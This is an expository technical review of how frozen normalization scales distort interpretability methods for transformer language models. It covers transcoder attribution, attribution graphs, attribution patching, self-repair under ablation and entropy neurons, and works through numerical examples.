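Dictionary learning extends attribution from whole layers to features, which are directions in activation space. Each feature is active on few tokens and often matches a recognizable concept. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) traces features through MLPs using transcoders. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer that approximates an MLP while keeping most of its own neurons at zero. Each hidden neuron is a feature, with an encoder vector that determines when it activates and a decoder vector that it writes to the residual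 stream.

An earlier feature's contribution to a later one at the same token is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on weights, so Dunefsky and colleagues can study it without running the model. For effects that pass through an attention head, they also multiply by the attention score from the current text.

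Their main derivation includes no normalization layer. If the later transcoder takes the normalized vector as input, as the MLP it imitates does, the contribution must also be multiplied by $1/\sigma$. As in direct logit attribution, this factor affects comparisons across tokens but not the ranking at a single token.

The same question arises when Dunefsky and colleagues rank the whole vocabulary by how strongly each token's embedding would activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP, the top entries are "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames. In the real model, each token's vector has its own scale, which could reorder the list, though a pattern this clear would probably survive.

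### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made the frozen scale central to a method for tracing a language model's response to a single prompt. Their paper, *Circuit Tracing*, uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The method produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and output logits, and whose edges are the linear effects of one node on another. They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

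Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and the normalization scales at their values on the prompt. They compute the edges with a backward pass that treats these and the MLP outputs as constants. Treating the MLP outputs as constants removes every path through the original MLPs, so one feature influences the next only along the residual stream and through attention heads. A feature's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, and the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that each feature applies to this input.

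The graph also reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly, but only because Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors as constants. Without this correction, and with attention running normally, their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model on only about half the test prompts. They note that an exact match doesn't guarantee the corrected version uses the same mechanisms as the model.

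They compare the corrected version to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away. This comparison is too generous for normalization, because a first-order Taylor approximation has the right slope at the point and a frozen scale usually doesn't. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the frozen calculation gives a slope of zero in the direction of $b$, which is wrong even for the smallest change. When Ameisen and colleagues tested perturbations, the sizes of the effects diverged from those in the real model, and they suspect that the frozen scales are the cause.

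The graph also omits any influence that passes through a frozen quantity. Ameisen and colleagues give an example involving attention. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", their model completes the acronym with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They think the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns. Similarly, a feature that writes a vector like $b$ gets an edge of zero to the logit, however much it changes the final scale. This matters most for entropy neurons, which act mainly by changing that scale.

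The appendix of *Circuit Tracing* expands each edge into paths and describes every step through a head as an attention weight times the head's weight matrix. This formula omits the normalization scale $\sigma$. Freezing $\sigma$ makes it a constant but doesn't remove it, so the backward pass still multiplies by $1/\sigma$ at every normalization layer a path crosses. Anyone who recomputes an edge from the weights has to include these factors.

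Frozen scales also affect the length of paths in a graph. The stream grows with depth in the 18-layer model, as it does in GPT-2, so early information fades unless the model keeps amplifying it. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, every round of amplification adds a node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one path ran through seven steps, all Copenhagen features. Cross-layer features, which can each write to all later layers, reduced this chain to features in layer 1. In two graphs of a single prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide a real sequence. In this case, it left out Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other.

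Other researchers have since built open tools for this kind of analysis. The circuit-tracer library, whose project page is titled *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, computes the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on later features and logits. Users can also set features to any value and observe the output. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

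Users can test how any such tool treats the scale in its attributions and its interventions. To test the attributions, they can add up all contributions to a feature's input, including constant terms. If the scales are frozen, the sum equals the input. If they are live, the contributions that pass through a normalization layer to the next weights add up to roughly zero, because making the whole vector longer doesn't change the normalized result. To test the interventions, users can enlarge a component perpendicular to a token's row in the folded unembedding, just before the final normalization layer. If the token's logit changes, the scale is live. An intervention that also holds the scale fixed can't reveal an error in a frozen-scale attribution, because it relies on the same assumption.

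### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from an output and passes its value backward through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. Ferrando and colleagues cite four papers from 2021 to 2024 that apply the method to transformers, with special propagation rules to keep the total constant from layer to layer.

The ordinary gradient does not meet this requirement at a normalization layer. In the example, multiplying $a$ and $b$ by their gradients gives 1.54 and $-1.54$, which add up to 0 although the logit is 2.4. Blocking the gradient through the scale gives 2.4 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, which add up to the logit.

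However, different splits can add up to the same logit. One could also divide the logit in proportion to how much each component adds to the squared length of the stream vector, which is 36 for $a$ and 64 for $b$. This gives $a$ a share of 0.86 and $b$ a share of 1.54, which again add up to 2.4. The rule is bad because it assigns most of the logit to $b$, even though removing $b$ raises the logit. The shares add up under both rules, so that isn't evidence for either. The frozen-scale split is better because it follows the model's weights.

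### "Locally linear" language models

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied the blocked gradient most widely, to every nonlinear operation between the input embeddings and the prediction. He treated the scale of each RMSNorm layer, the softmax output of each attention head and the nonlinear factor of each activation function as constants in the backward pass, leaving the forward pass unchanged. The result is one matrix per input token, which he calls the detached Jacobian. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives the vector from which the model predicts the next token.

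This needs no constant term in the many open models whose linear layers have no biases. Golden tested it on Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models, up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstruction error was about one millionth of the output's standard deviation in 32-bit arithmetic and about one thousandth in 16-bit. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

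He then used singular value decomposition to split each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength. A few pairs dominated each matrix. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which continues the prompt with "most", the strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "one", and the input directions often corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin".

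The tiny reconstruction error confirms that the code blocks the right gradients, but it doesn't show that the model behaves like this matrix. For any single input and output, many matrices turn one into the other. Golden states that his reconstruction holds only at the exact input where he computed it, so he has to recompute the matrices for every prompt.

A function is usually called locally linear if a single linear map describes it throughout a small region. Golden's approach comes partly from earlier work on image-denoising networks with ReLU activations and no biases, which have this property. Their ordinary Jacobian reproduces the output exactly and stays the same until the input changes enough to switch a neuron on or off, so it also predicts the response to small changes. In a language model, the ordinary Jacobian approximates the response to small changes, but a different matrix,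 the detached Jacobian, reproduces the output. Golden's paper is also titled *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, which describes the result better because it doesn't suggest that the mapping holds for nearby inputs.

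## How far frozen-scale estimates are from measured effects

A frozen scale reproduces the model's output exactly on the original text, so its errors appear only when someone changes a component and recomputes the output. Several teams have compared such measurements with frozen-scale estimates. Their numbers are easy to misread because the teams use "direct effect" for two different quantities.

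### Two meanings of "direct effect"

Let $x$ be the final residual stream vector at one position, $c$ the output of one component, and $u$ the row of the folded unembedding for one token. Leaving out bias terms, the component's two effects on the token's logit are

$$\mathrm{frozen}(c) = \frac{u\cdot c}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{live}(c) = \frac{u\cdot x}{\sigma(x)} - \frac{u\cdot(x-c)}{\sigma(x-c)}.$$

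Baroni and colleagues call the live-scale effect the direct effect and the frozen-scale effect direct logit attribution. Stolfo and colleagues call the frozen-scale effect the direct effect and the live-scale effect the total effect. They also measure the loss instead of a logit. They replace the activation $n_i$ of a final-layer neuron with its average $\bar n_i$, which changes the stream vector to $x^{-i} = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,w_i$, where $w_i$ holds the neuron's output weights. If $\mathcal{L}(x, s)$ is the loss when the final normalization layer centers $x$ and divides it by $s$, their two measures are

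$$\mathrm{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(x,\sigma(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i},\sigma(x))\big|, \qquad \mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(x,\sigma(x)) - \mathcal{L}(x^{-i},\sigma(x^{-i}))\big|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens.

Baroni and colleagues treat the final scale as part of the output step, so they count its response to a missing component as part of the direct effect. But Stolfo and colleagues treat the scale as an intermediate variable, like a later neuron, and hold it fixed.

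*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) study how models respond to damage, and both use the term as Stolfo and colleagues do. They also measure a third quantity, the change in the output when every layer after the component can respond.

| Work | Scale frozen | Only the final scale responds | Everything later responds |
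|---|---|---|---|
| Baroni and colleagues | Direct logit attribution | Direct effect | – |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Direct effect | Total effect | Total effect |
| McGrath and colleagues | Direct effect | – | Total effect |
| Rushing and Nanda | Direct effect | – | Change in logit |

For Stolfo and colleagues the last two columns coincide, because only the final normalization layer and the unembedding come after a final-layer neuron.

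The frozen-scale and live-scale effects differ by an amount that is easy to work out. Let $\ell$ be the token's original logit and $k = \sigma(x)/\sigma(x-c)$ the old scale divided by the new one. Then

$$\mathrm{frozen}(c) - \mathrm{live}(c) = (k-1)\,\big(\ell - \mathrm{frozen}(c)\big).$$

The error in a frozen-scale estimate is the relative change in $1/\sigma$ times the logit that remains without the component, so a small change in the scale can matter a lot when the logit is large. Suppose a token has a logit of 10 and a head contributes 0.5 of it. If removing the head makes the scale 5 percent smaller, the new logit is $9.5/0.95 = 10$. The frozen-scale estimate is a loss of 0.5, but the live-scale effect is zero.

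### Direct logit attribution in GPT-2 small

Baroni and colleagues compared the frozen-scale and live-scale effects of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from The Pile, a large text dataset, after filtering out sequences with tokens that never occur in their fine-tuning data. At each position, they looked at the logit of the actual next token. Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the two effects, divided by the average absolute live-scale effect.

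Direct logit attribution differed from the live-scale effect by 49 percent (95 percent confidence interval 30 to 66). The error was 58 percent (39 to 75) in a control model fine-tuned without removing normalization. These intervals overlap so much that the higher figure is not evidence that fine-tuning made the estimates worse. In a version of the model without normalization, the error was 0 percent, as it must be because the two formulas are identical when the divisor is constant. This result therefore confirms only that the code is correct.

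An error of 49 percent could mean that the estimate for every head is off by about half, or that the estimates are good for the few important heads and bad for the rest. Suppose 10 heads each have a live-scale effect of 1 and an error of 0.1, while the other 134 each have an effect of 0.05 and an error of 0.05. The errors add up to 7.7 and the effects to 16.7, which gives 46 percent, even though the estimates for the ten important heads are within 10 percent. A researcher looking for the most important heads could tolerate the second kind of error but not the first. Taking absolute values also hides whether the frozen-scale estimates are too high or too low.

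Baroni and colleagues say they averaged before dividing because they saw no consistent proportional relationship between the two effects across samples. That rules out a simple correction, such as multiplying every estimate by the same constant.

The 49 percent also applies to a single token's logit, but many circuit analyses measure the difference between two logits. The error formula still holds if $\ell$ is that difference, which is usually smaller than a logit. With a scale change of 2 percent, a remaining logit of 15 gives an error of 0.3, while a remaining difference of 3 gives an error of 0.06.

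Centering the unembedding matters for a similar reason. Without it, all the logits can share a large common part, which the scale also multiplies. Softmax cancels the resulting shift, but an error measured on a single logit includes it. Rushing and Nanda center their logits to avoid this. The formulas of Baroni and colleagues don't include centering, so if their unembedding was not centered, some of the 49 percent has no effect on the model's predictions.

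Stolfo and colleagues found much closer agreement for neurons. They compared frozen-scale estimates with measured effects on 25,600 tokens for 100 randomly chosen final-layer neurons in GPT-2 small and found no significant difference. The difference was large only for six entropy neurons, which they had picked because they suspected them of acting through the scale. This is consistent with the result for heads. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of one of a layer's 3,072 neurons with its average, which leaves the neuron's usual contribution in place, while Baroni and colleagues subtracted a head's entire output, which changes the length of the vector much more.

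### Attribution patching

Activation patching measures what one activation contributes to a behavior by copying it from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains the method with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. In the second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the second prompt, replaces one activation with its value from the first, and measures how far the prediction moves from "John" toward "Mary".

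Activation patching needs a separate run for each activation. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the difference between each activation's values in the two forward passes by the gradient. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times as fast for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

A gradient is accurate for small changes, but a normalization layer can make it badly wrong for large ones. In the extreme case, removing the entire stream vector before the final normalization layer reduces the logit to zero, apart from any bias. The gradient predicts no change, because a normalization layer's derivative along its own input is zero. Shrinking the vector by half or by 99 percent does leave the logit unchanged, as long as $\epsilon$ is negligible. The logit changes only when the vector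 is almost zero.

Patching normally swaps in another vector instead of zeros, and the same error then appears in a milder form. Suppose the old and new stream vectors have the same length and an angle $\theta$ between them, and let $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ be the logit differences that they produce. Working through the gradient gives a predicted result of

$$\ell_1 + \ell_0\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

instead of $\ell_1$. If $\ell_0$ is $-3$, $\ell_1$ is 3 and the angle is 60 degrees, the prediction is 1.5. The estimated change is 4.5, but the true change is 6. Blocking the gradient through the scale gives exactly 6, because the scale is the same before and after the patch.

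Nanda developed the method with a team at Anthropic. They expected it to be nearly perfect for residual stream patches close to the output, where little besides the unembedding remains, and were surprised that normalization made it inaccurate there. In Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small, the estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP, but good for the outputs of the other layers and of individual heads. Nanda's explanation is that a head's output is usually almost perpendicular to the rest of the stream, so patching it barely changes the stream's norm and the normalization layer responds almost linearly. Nanda suggested treating the scales as constants for large patches, but warned that this is wrong if the model uses them in its computation.

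Removing layer normalization did not make attribution patching more accurate in GPT-2 small, which suggests that normalization is not the main source of the method's error. Baroni and colleagues used 480 indirect-object prompts, with every order of the names and with varying places and objects. They patched the residual stream before each block, where the method is known to do badly, and compared the estimates with real activation patching in the original model, the fine-tuned control and the normalization-free model. The results were very similar in all three. For each layer, they subtracted the normalization-free model's total error from the control's, so a positive number means that removing normalization helped. The average over the 12 layers was $-0.026$, with a standard deviation of 0.082. This is about one standard error below zero, so there was no clear deterioration either.

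Baroni and colleagues conclude that the softmax and the MLPs must be the main limits on the estimates' accuracy. This is plausible, because Nanda lists five nonlinearities in a transformer, and removing layer normalization leaves the attention softmax, the neurons' activation functions, the multiplication of values by attention weights, and the final softmax. Swapping a whole residual stream vector in an early layer changes the inputs of every later head and neuron. The algebra above covers only the final normalization layer, and an average over all layers could hide a gain near the output if losses elsewhere cancel it. The test also doesn't cover patches to single heads, where the method already worked well.

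### Self-repair through the scale

When researchers remove a component, the output often changes less than the frozen-scale estimate predicts. Researchers call this self-repair. Changes in the final layer normalization scale are one of several causes.

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how later layers compensate for an ablated attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinchilla language model. On each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport an athlete plays, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt (resample ablation). A later attention layer often made up part of the lost contribution, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. That figure counts only changes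 in later attention layers and MLPs, calculated with the final scale held fixed, so it includes no effect from changes in the scale.

Rushing and Nanda did include the scale. They replaced the outputs of individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own frozen-scale effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. When the head is in the last layer and nothing but the final normalization layer responds, the change in the logit is

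$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = (k-1)\,\ell + k\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's frozen-scale effect. With the head's output set to zero, this is the error formula from above in another arrangement.

Rushing and Nanda could isolate the scale's part in repair in the Pythia models, whose blocks run attention and the MLP in parallel. No layer follows a head in the last block, so any repair after ablating it has to come from the scale. For one such head in Pythia-160M, they examined the 2 percent of tokens where its effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation, and 100 percent under zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. They think the scale shrinks because a model's components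 tend to push in the same direction. The output of a head that strongly supports the correct token points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector.

To estimate the scale's share more generally, they added up the changes in all later heads and MLPs and attributed the remaining self-repair to the scale. On average, the scale accounted for about 30 percent of a head's effect in many layers of the models they tried. This average covers only the top 2 percent of tokens for each head, and they clipped each ratio to between 0 and 100 percent because the unclipped averages were too extreme to be meaningful. They point out that the same 30 percent could arise if the scale's repair exceeded the head's whole effect on 30 percent of tokens. Elsewhere they describe the number as a share of all self-repair, but the calculation gives a share of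 the head's effect. They treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

The 30 percent is closer to Baroni and colleagues' 49 percent than it looks, because they divide the error by the live-scale effect. If a head has a frozen-scale effect of 1 and the scale offsets 0.3 of that loss, the live-scale effect is 0.7. The error of 0.3 is 30 percent of the frozen-scale effect and 43 percent of the live-scale effect. The agreement is only rough, because the two studies differ in their tokens, their way of removing a head and their averaging.

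A smaller scale enlarges every logit by the same factor, including those of wrong tokens, so "repair" overstates its effect. If the correct token's centered logit is negative, a smaller scale lowers it further. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but they came to see the part due to the scale as a side effect of ablation reducing the norm of the residual stream. They advise researchers to avoid replacing outputs with zeros, or to freeze the scales during the ablation.

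*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) supports that advice with an experiment on GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, heads called name movers copy the right name, and backup heads take over when researchers remove them. The paper's method tries to identify the backup heads from how components respond to the removal. Its AUC, roughly the chance that it ranks a real backup head above another head, was 0.941 with live scales and 0.983 with scales frozen at the intact model's values. Rescaling had been adding noise, and the backup behavior remains without it.

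A gradient through a live scale includes this compensation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that this makes the gradient underestimate the importance of components, and proposes blocking the gradient through the scale. Which gradient is better depends on what importance means. Only the ordinary gradient correctly predicts how the model will respond to a small change. The blocked gradient is better for measuring a component's own contribution, excluding its effect on the scaling of all the others.

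### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen scales are why their attribution graphs mispredict the sizes of intervention effects. The results for heads fit this explanation but don't establish it, because frozen attention patterns and transcoder errors can also distort the predicted sizes.

The frozen scale also affects which features appear in a graph. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) builds its graphs the same way, then keeps only the features that together account for 80 percent of the contribution to the final logit and the edges that account for 95 percent of the total edge effect. Both percentages are calculated from frozen-scale effects, so a feature that works mainly by increasing the norm of the residual stream would be among the first removed.

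A researcher could measure how much of the error in a graph's predictions comes from normalization by running each feature intervention twice, once with live scales and once with the scales saved from the original run, recomputing attention and MLP outputs both times. The difference between the two runs is the part due to normalization. *Conditional Co-Ablation* does this for heads, and first checks that replaying the saved values on a run with no ablation reproduces the logits to within 0.001. The same check would catch a mistake in the code for feature interventions.

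### When the error is small

At the final normalization layer, the error depends on the ratio $k$ and on the logit that remains. The ratio depends on the component's length relative to the whole stream vector and on whether the component points the same way as the rest of the vector. The table gives $k$ for a component perpendicular to the rest and for one exactly aligned with it, with all lengths measured after centering.

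| Component's length as a share of the whole vector | $k$ if perpendicular to the rest | $k$ if aligned with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.001 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.005 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.25 | 2.50 |

Removing a perpendicular component a tenth as long as the vector changes the scale $k$ by only half a percent, so freezing the scale is harmless for most purposes in that case. Removing an aligned component of the same length changes $k$ by 11 percent. The relative error stays about the same for smaller aligned components, because their contribution to the logit shrinks along with the error. Rushing and Nanda report that removing one last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5 percent, and their results suggest that heads are partly aligned with the stream on the tokens where they matter most.

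Frozen-scale estimates can be far off for very large components. Some models put enormous values into a few entries of the residual stream. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model with 340 million parameters, deleting the four largest entries before certain attention layers cut the average score on four tasks from 28.9 to 4.5 percent. When the normalization layers at those places kept their old scales, the score fell only to 15.2 percent, so about 44 percent of the damage came from normalization enlarging the other entries. On one task, freezing the scale prevented almost all of the loss (29.7 percent, against 30.5 for the intact model), so a frozen-scale estimate would have missed most of the harm. On another, it prevented very little (7.0 against 38.3).

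These problems occur together at the first token of a text. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium, attention in layer 3 lengthens the vector at the first position from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. Removing what that layer writes there would make the scale about seven times smaller, and the next normalization layer would enlarge everything else in the vector by the same factor. A small component at the same position barely affects such a large scale, so a scale saved from the same text works well for it, but an average over ordinary tokens would be far too small. This mostly affects the middle of the network, because the first token's vector shrinks back toward its original length in the last few layers.

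Whether these errors matter also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Dividing an existing logit among the components with a frozen scale introduces no error, because the shares add up exactly. Rushing and Nanda argue that finding a circuit is also fairly safe, since it only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. Components vary so widely in importance that losing a third of an effect rarely changes how one is classified, though it can in borderline cases. Predicting the result of an intervention requires the live scale. At the final layer this takes almost no computation, because a researcher can compute $\sigma(x-c)$ from the stored vectors and correct each estimate without running the model again. Earlier in the network, a changed scale also alters attention patterns and neurons, so only a new run gives the right answer.

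## Neurons that set the model's confidence through the final scale

A frozen-scale estimate misses the effect of any component that acts only by changing the scale. Language models contain a few neurons, mostly in the last MLP, that act almost entirely this way. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the model's prediction, which is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. They rarely change which token ranks first.

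### How a neuron can change every logit at once

An entropy neuron affects the prediction in four steps:

1. The neuron activates and adds a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream.
2. These weights point in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, so the addition itself barely changes any logit.
3. The stream vector gets longer, and the final scale rises.
4. The final normalization layer divides the whole vector by the larger scale, so every logit shrinks by the same factor.

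Raising the softmax temperature has the same effect, because it also divides all the logits by one number.

The component $b$ from the earlier two-component example adds nothing to the top token's logit directly but lowers it from 4 to 2.4 by raising the scale. If the only rival token has a logit of 0 with or without $b$, then $b$ lowers the top token's probability from 0.982 to 0.917 and raises the entropy from 0.09 to 0.29 nats, without changing the ranking.

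This can reduce the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. $b$ raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.09 if the top token is correct and lowers it from 4.02 to 2.49 if the rival is correct. So $b$ lowers the average loss if the top token is wrong more than about 4 percent of the time.

In general, let $x_{\text{null}}$ be the part of the centered stream vector that lies in the ignored directions and $x_{\text{read}}$ the part perpendicular to it. The ignored part raises the temperature by the factor

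$$T = \sqrt{1 + \frac{|x_{\text{null}}|^2}{|x_{\text{read}}|^2}}.$$

Because the lengths are squared, a short $x_{\text{null}}$ has very little effect on the temperature. It has to be 14 percent as long as $x_{\text{read}}$ to raise the temperature by 1 percent, and 46 percent as long to raise it by 10 percent. An entropy neuron therefore needs large output weights or a large activation to have much effect, unless the stream already has a large component in the same direction. If $x_{\text{read}}$ has length 10 and $x_{\text{null}}$ is zero, adding an ignored vector of length 1 raises the scale by 0.5 percent. If $x_{\text{null}}$ already has length 5, adding the same vector in its direction raises the scale by 4.3 percent. Adding it in the opposite direction lowers the scale by 3.7 percent and makes the model more confident.

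The comparison with temperature is exact only if the folded unembedding has no bias. GPT-2's final normalization layer has an offset, which folding turns into a bias that the scale doesn't divide. A very large scale would therefore move GPT-2's prediction toward the distribution that the bias alone would produce, and could change the ranking of the tokens. LLaMA models have no such bias.

### Discovery

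Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, found such neurons while building a tool that draws a GPT model's computation as a graph. They ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons was among the layer's 100 most active more than 85 percent of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but projecting the weights onto the vocabulary gave a distribution closer to uniform than usual. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and guessed that they add a kind of constant bias to the residual stream, but did not test this by intervening on the neurons.

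Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, also found these neurons, using a different method. Weight decay penalizes large weights during training, so they expected neurons with large weights to be important. Most of those neurons responded to the token that opens a text. But neuron 945 in the last layer of one GPT-2 medium model had the 15th largest output weights and the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron in the model.

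They fixed this neuron's activation at a series of values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values raised the final scale steeply and increased the entropy, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. The loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident. A neuron one layer earlier, which writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine similarity $-0.886$), lowered both the scale and the entropy.

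Gurnee and colleagues introduced the term "entropy neuron" and the comparison with temperature. They warned that fixing an activation doesn't show how the model uses the neuron on ordinary text. They also saw cases in which raising the activation lowered the entropy, and took this as a sign that the mechanism may be more complicated. The formula for $T$ allows for such cases, because if the ignored part of the stream already points opposite to the neuron's output, the output first cancels some of it and shortens the vector. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this explanation.

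### The effective null space

Stolfo and colleagues worked out where entropy neurons write and measured how much of their effect passes through the scale. They began with the last layer of GPT-2 small, looking for neurons whose output weights $w$ are large but have a low value of

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{u_t\cdot w}{|u_t|\,|w|}\right),$$

where $u_t$ is token $t$'s row in the unembedding. Each term is the cosine of the angle between the neuron's output direction and a token's row. If the cosines are all nearly equal, the neuron pushes every logit by a similar amount, and the softmax cancels most of the push.

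For six neurons, freezing the scale hid a large part of the effect on the loss. For some of them, the frozen-scale effect was only a small fraction of the live-scale effect.

Singular value decomposition ranks a matrix's input directions by how strongly the matrix scales them (their singular values), which shows the directions that the unembedding nearly ignores. In GPT-2 small, the singular values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of 768. The unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so it could use every direction, but about a dozen have almost no effect on any logit. Folding and centering guarantee only one of these, the all-ones direction. Stolfo and colleagues call the dozen an effective null space because their singular values are tiny but mostly not exactly zero.

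They then measured how much of each neuron's output lies in this space:

$$\rho = \frac{|V_0^{\top} w|}{|w|}.$$

The columns of $V_0$ are the $k$ weakest input directions, with $k = 12$ for GPT-2 small. A randomly oriented vector would have a $\rho$ of about 0.125, the square root of 12/768. All six entropy neurons write almost entirely into the effective null space. Among last-layer neurons, those with the highest $\rho$ also had the largest share of their effect pass through the scale. Stolfo and colleagues define this share as 1 minus the ratio of the neuron's effect with the scale frozen to its effect with the scale free to change.

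The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, LLaMA 2 7B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For the strongest neurons, the share was about 80 percent in GPT-2 small, LLaMA 2 and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in Pythia and Gemma. LLaMA 2 uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism works without centering. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of each last-layer neuron in LLaMA 2 with its average over 4,000 tokens. For the entropy neurons, this changed the entropy but rarely the top token.

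The share of a neuron's effect that passes through the final scale is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much the neuron matters. A neuron with a negligible effect could have a share of 80 percent. Stolfo and colleagues chose the ratio because the absolute size of the effect through the scale would also pick out neurons with large weights that strongly favor particular tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly sets activations to zero, helps create the unembedding's null space. Dropout favors storing information redundantly, which could make some directions of the unembedding superfluous. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The unembedding's singular values were generally lower with dropout, and the gap was largest for the ten or so smallest. The comparison covered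 only the unembeddings of one pair of models, so the idea that dropout also produces more entropy neurons remains a hypothesis.

### Hedging on ordinary and repeated text

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small is 11.2378 (neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer when counting from 0). To find out what it does on ordinary text, Stolfo and colleagues reset its activation to its mean whenever it exceeded the mean, which they call clipping. The neuron's activation raised the loss slightly where the model was right and lowered it much more where the model was confidently wrong. For example, after the token "Mes" in one web text, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron's activation kept the loss from rising further. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA 2 showed the same pattern. Because clipping starts from naturally occurring activations, these results answer part of Gurnee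 and colleagues' warning.

Repeated text is a good test of hedging because induction heads continue a repeated passage as before, which makes the model very confident. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 200-token sequences, each made by repeating 100 tokens of web text. They used 100 sequences according to the main text and 500 according to an appendix. Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half of each sequence, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

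Clipping neuron 11.2378 in the second half to its mean from the first reduced the entropy by up to 70 percent, so the neuron had kept the model from being even more confident. The percentage overstates the absolute change because entropy is already low on repeated text. Clipping two of the other neurons, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised the entropy, so not every entropy neuron makes the model less certain. On 1,000 natural texts that repeat a sequence of six tokens, clipping 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20 percent.

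Neuron 11.2870 activates strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition. Stolfo and colleagues think this is useful because copying is risky at that point. For example, a text that mentions "Mr. Smith" may later follow "Mr." with a different name.

Another experiment tested whether induction heads cause the change in activation. GPT-2's heads often attend to the first token when inactive, so forcing a head to attend only to that token effectively switches it off. The experiment did this to the three strongest induction heads, L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9 (the first number is the layer and the second the head). Switching off L5H1 lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the others alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level in the first half. Switching off comparable heads from the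 same layers had little effect.

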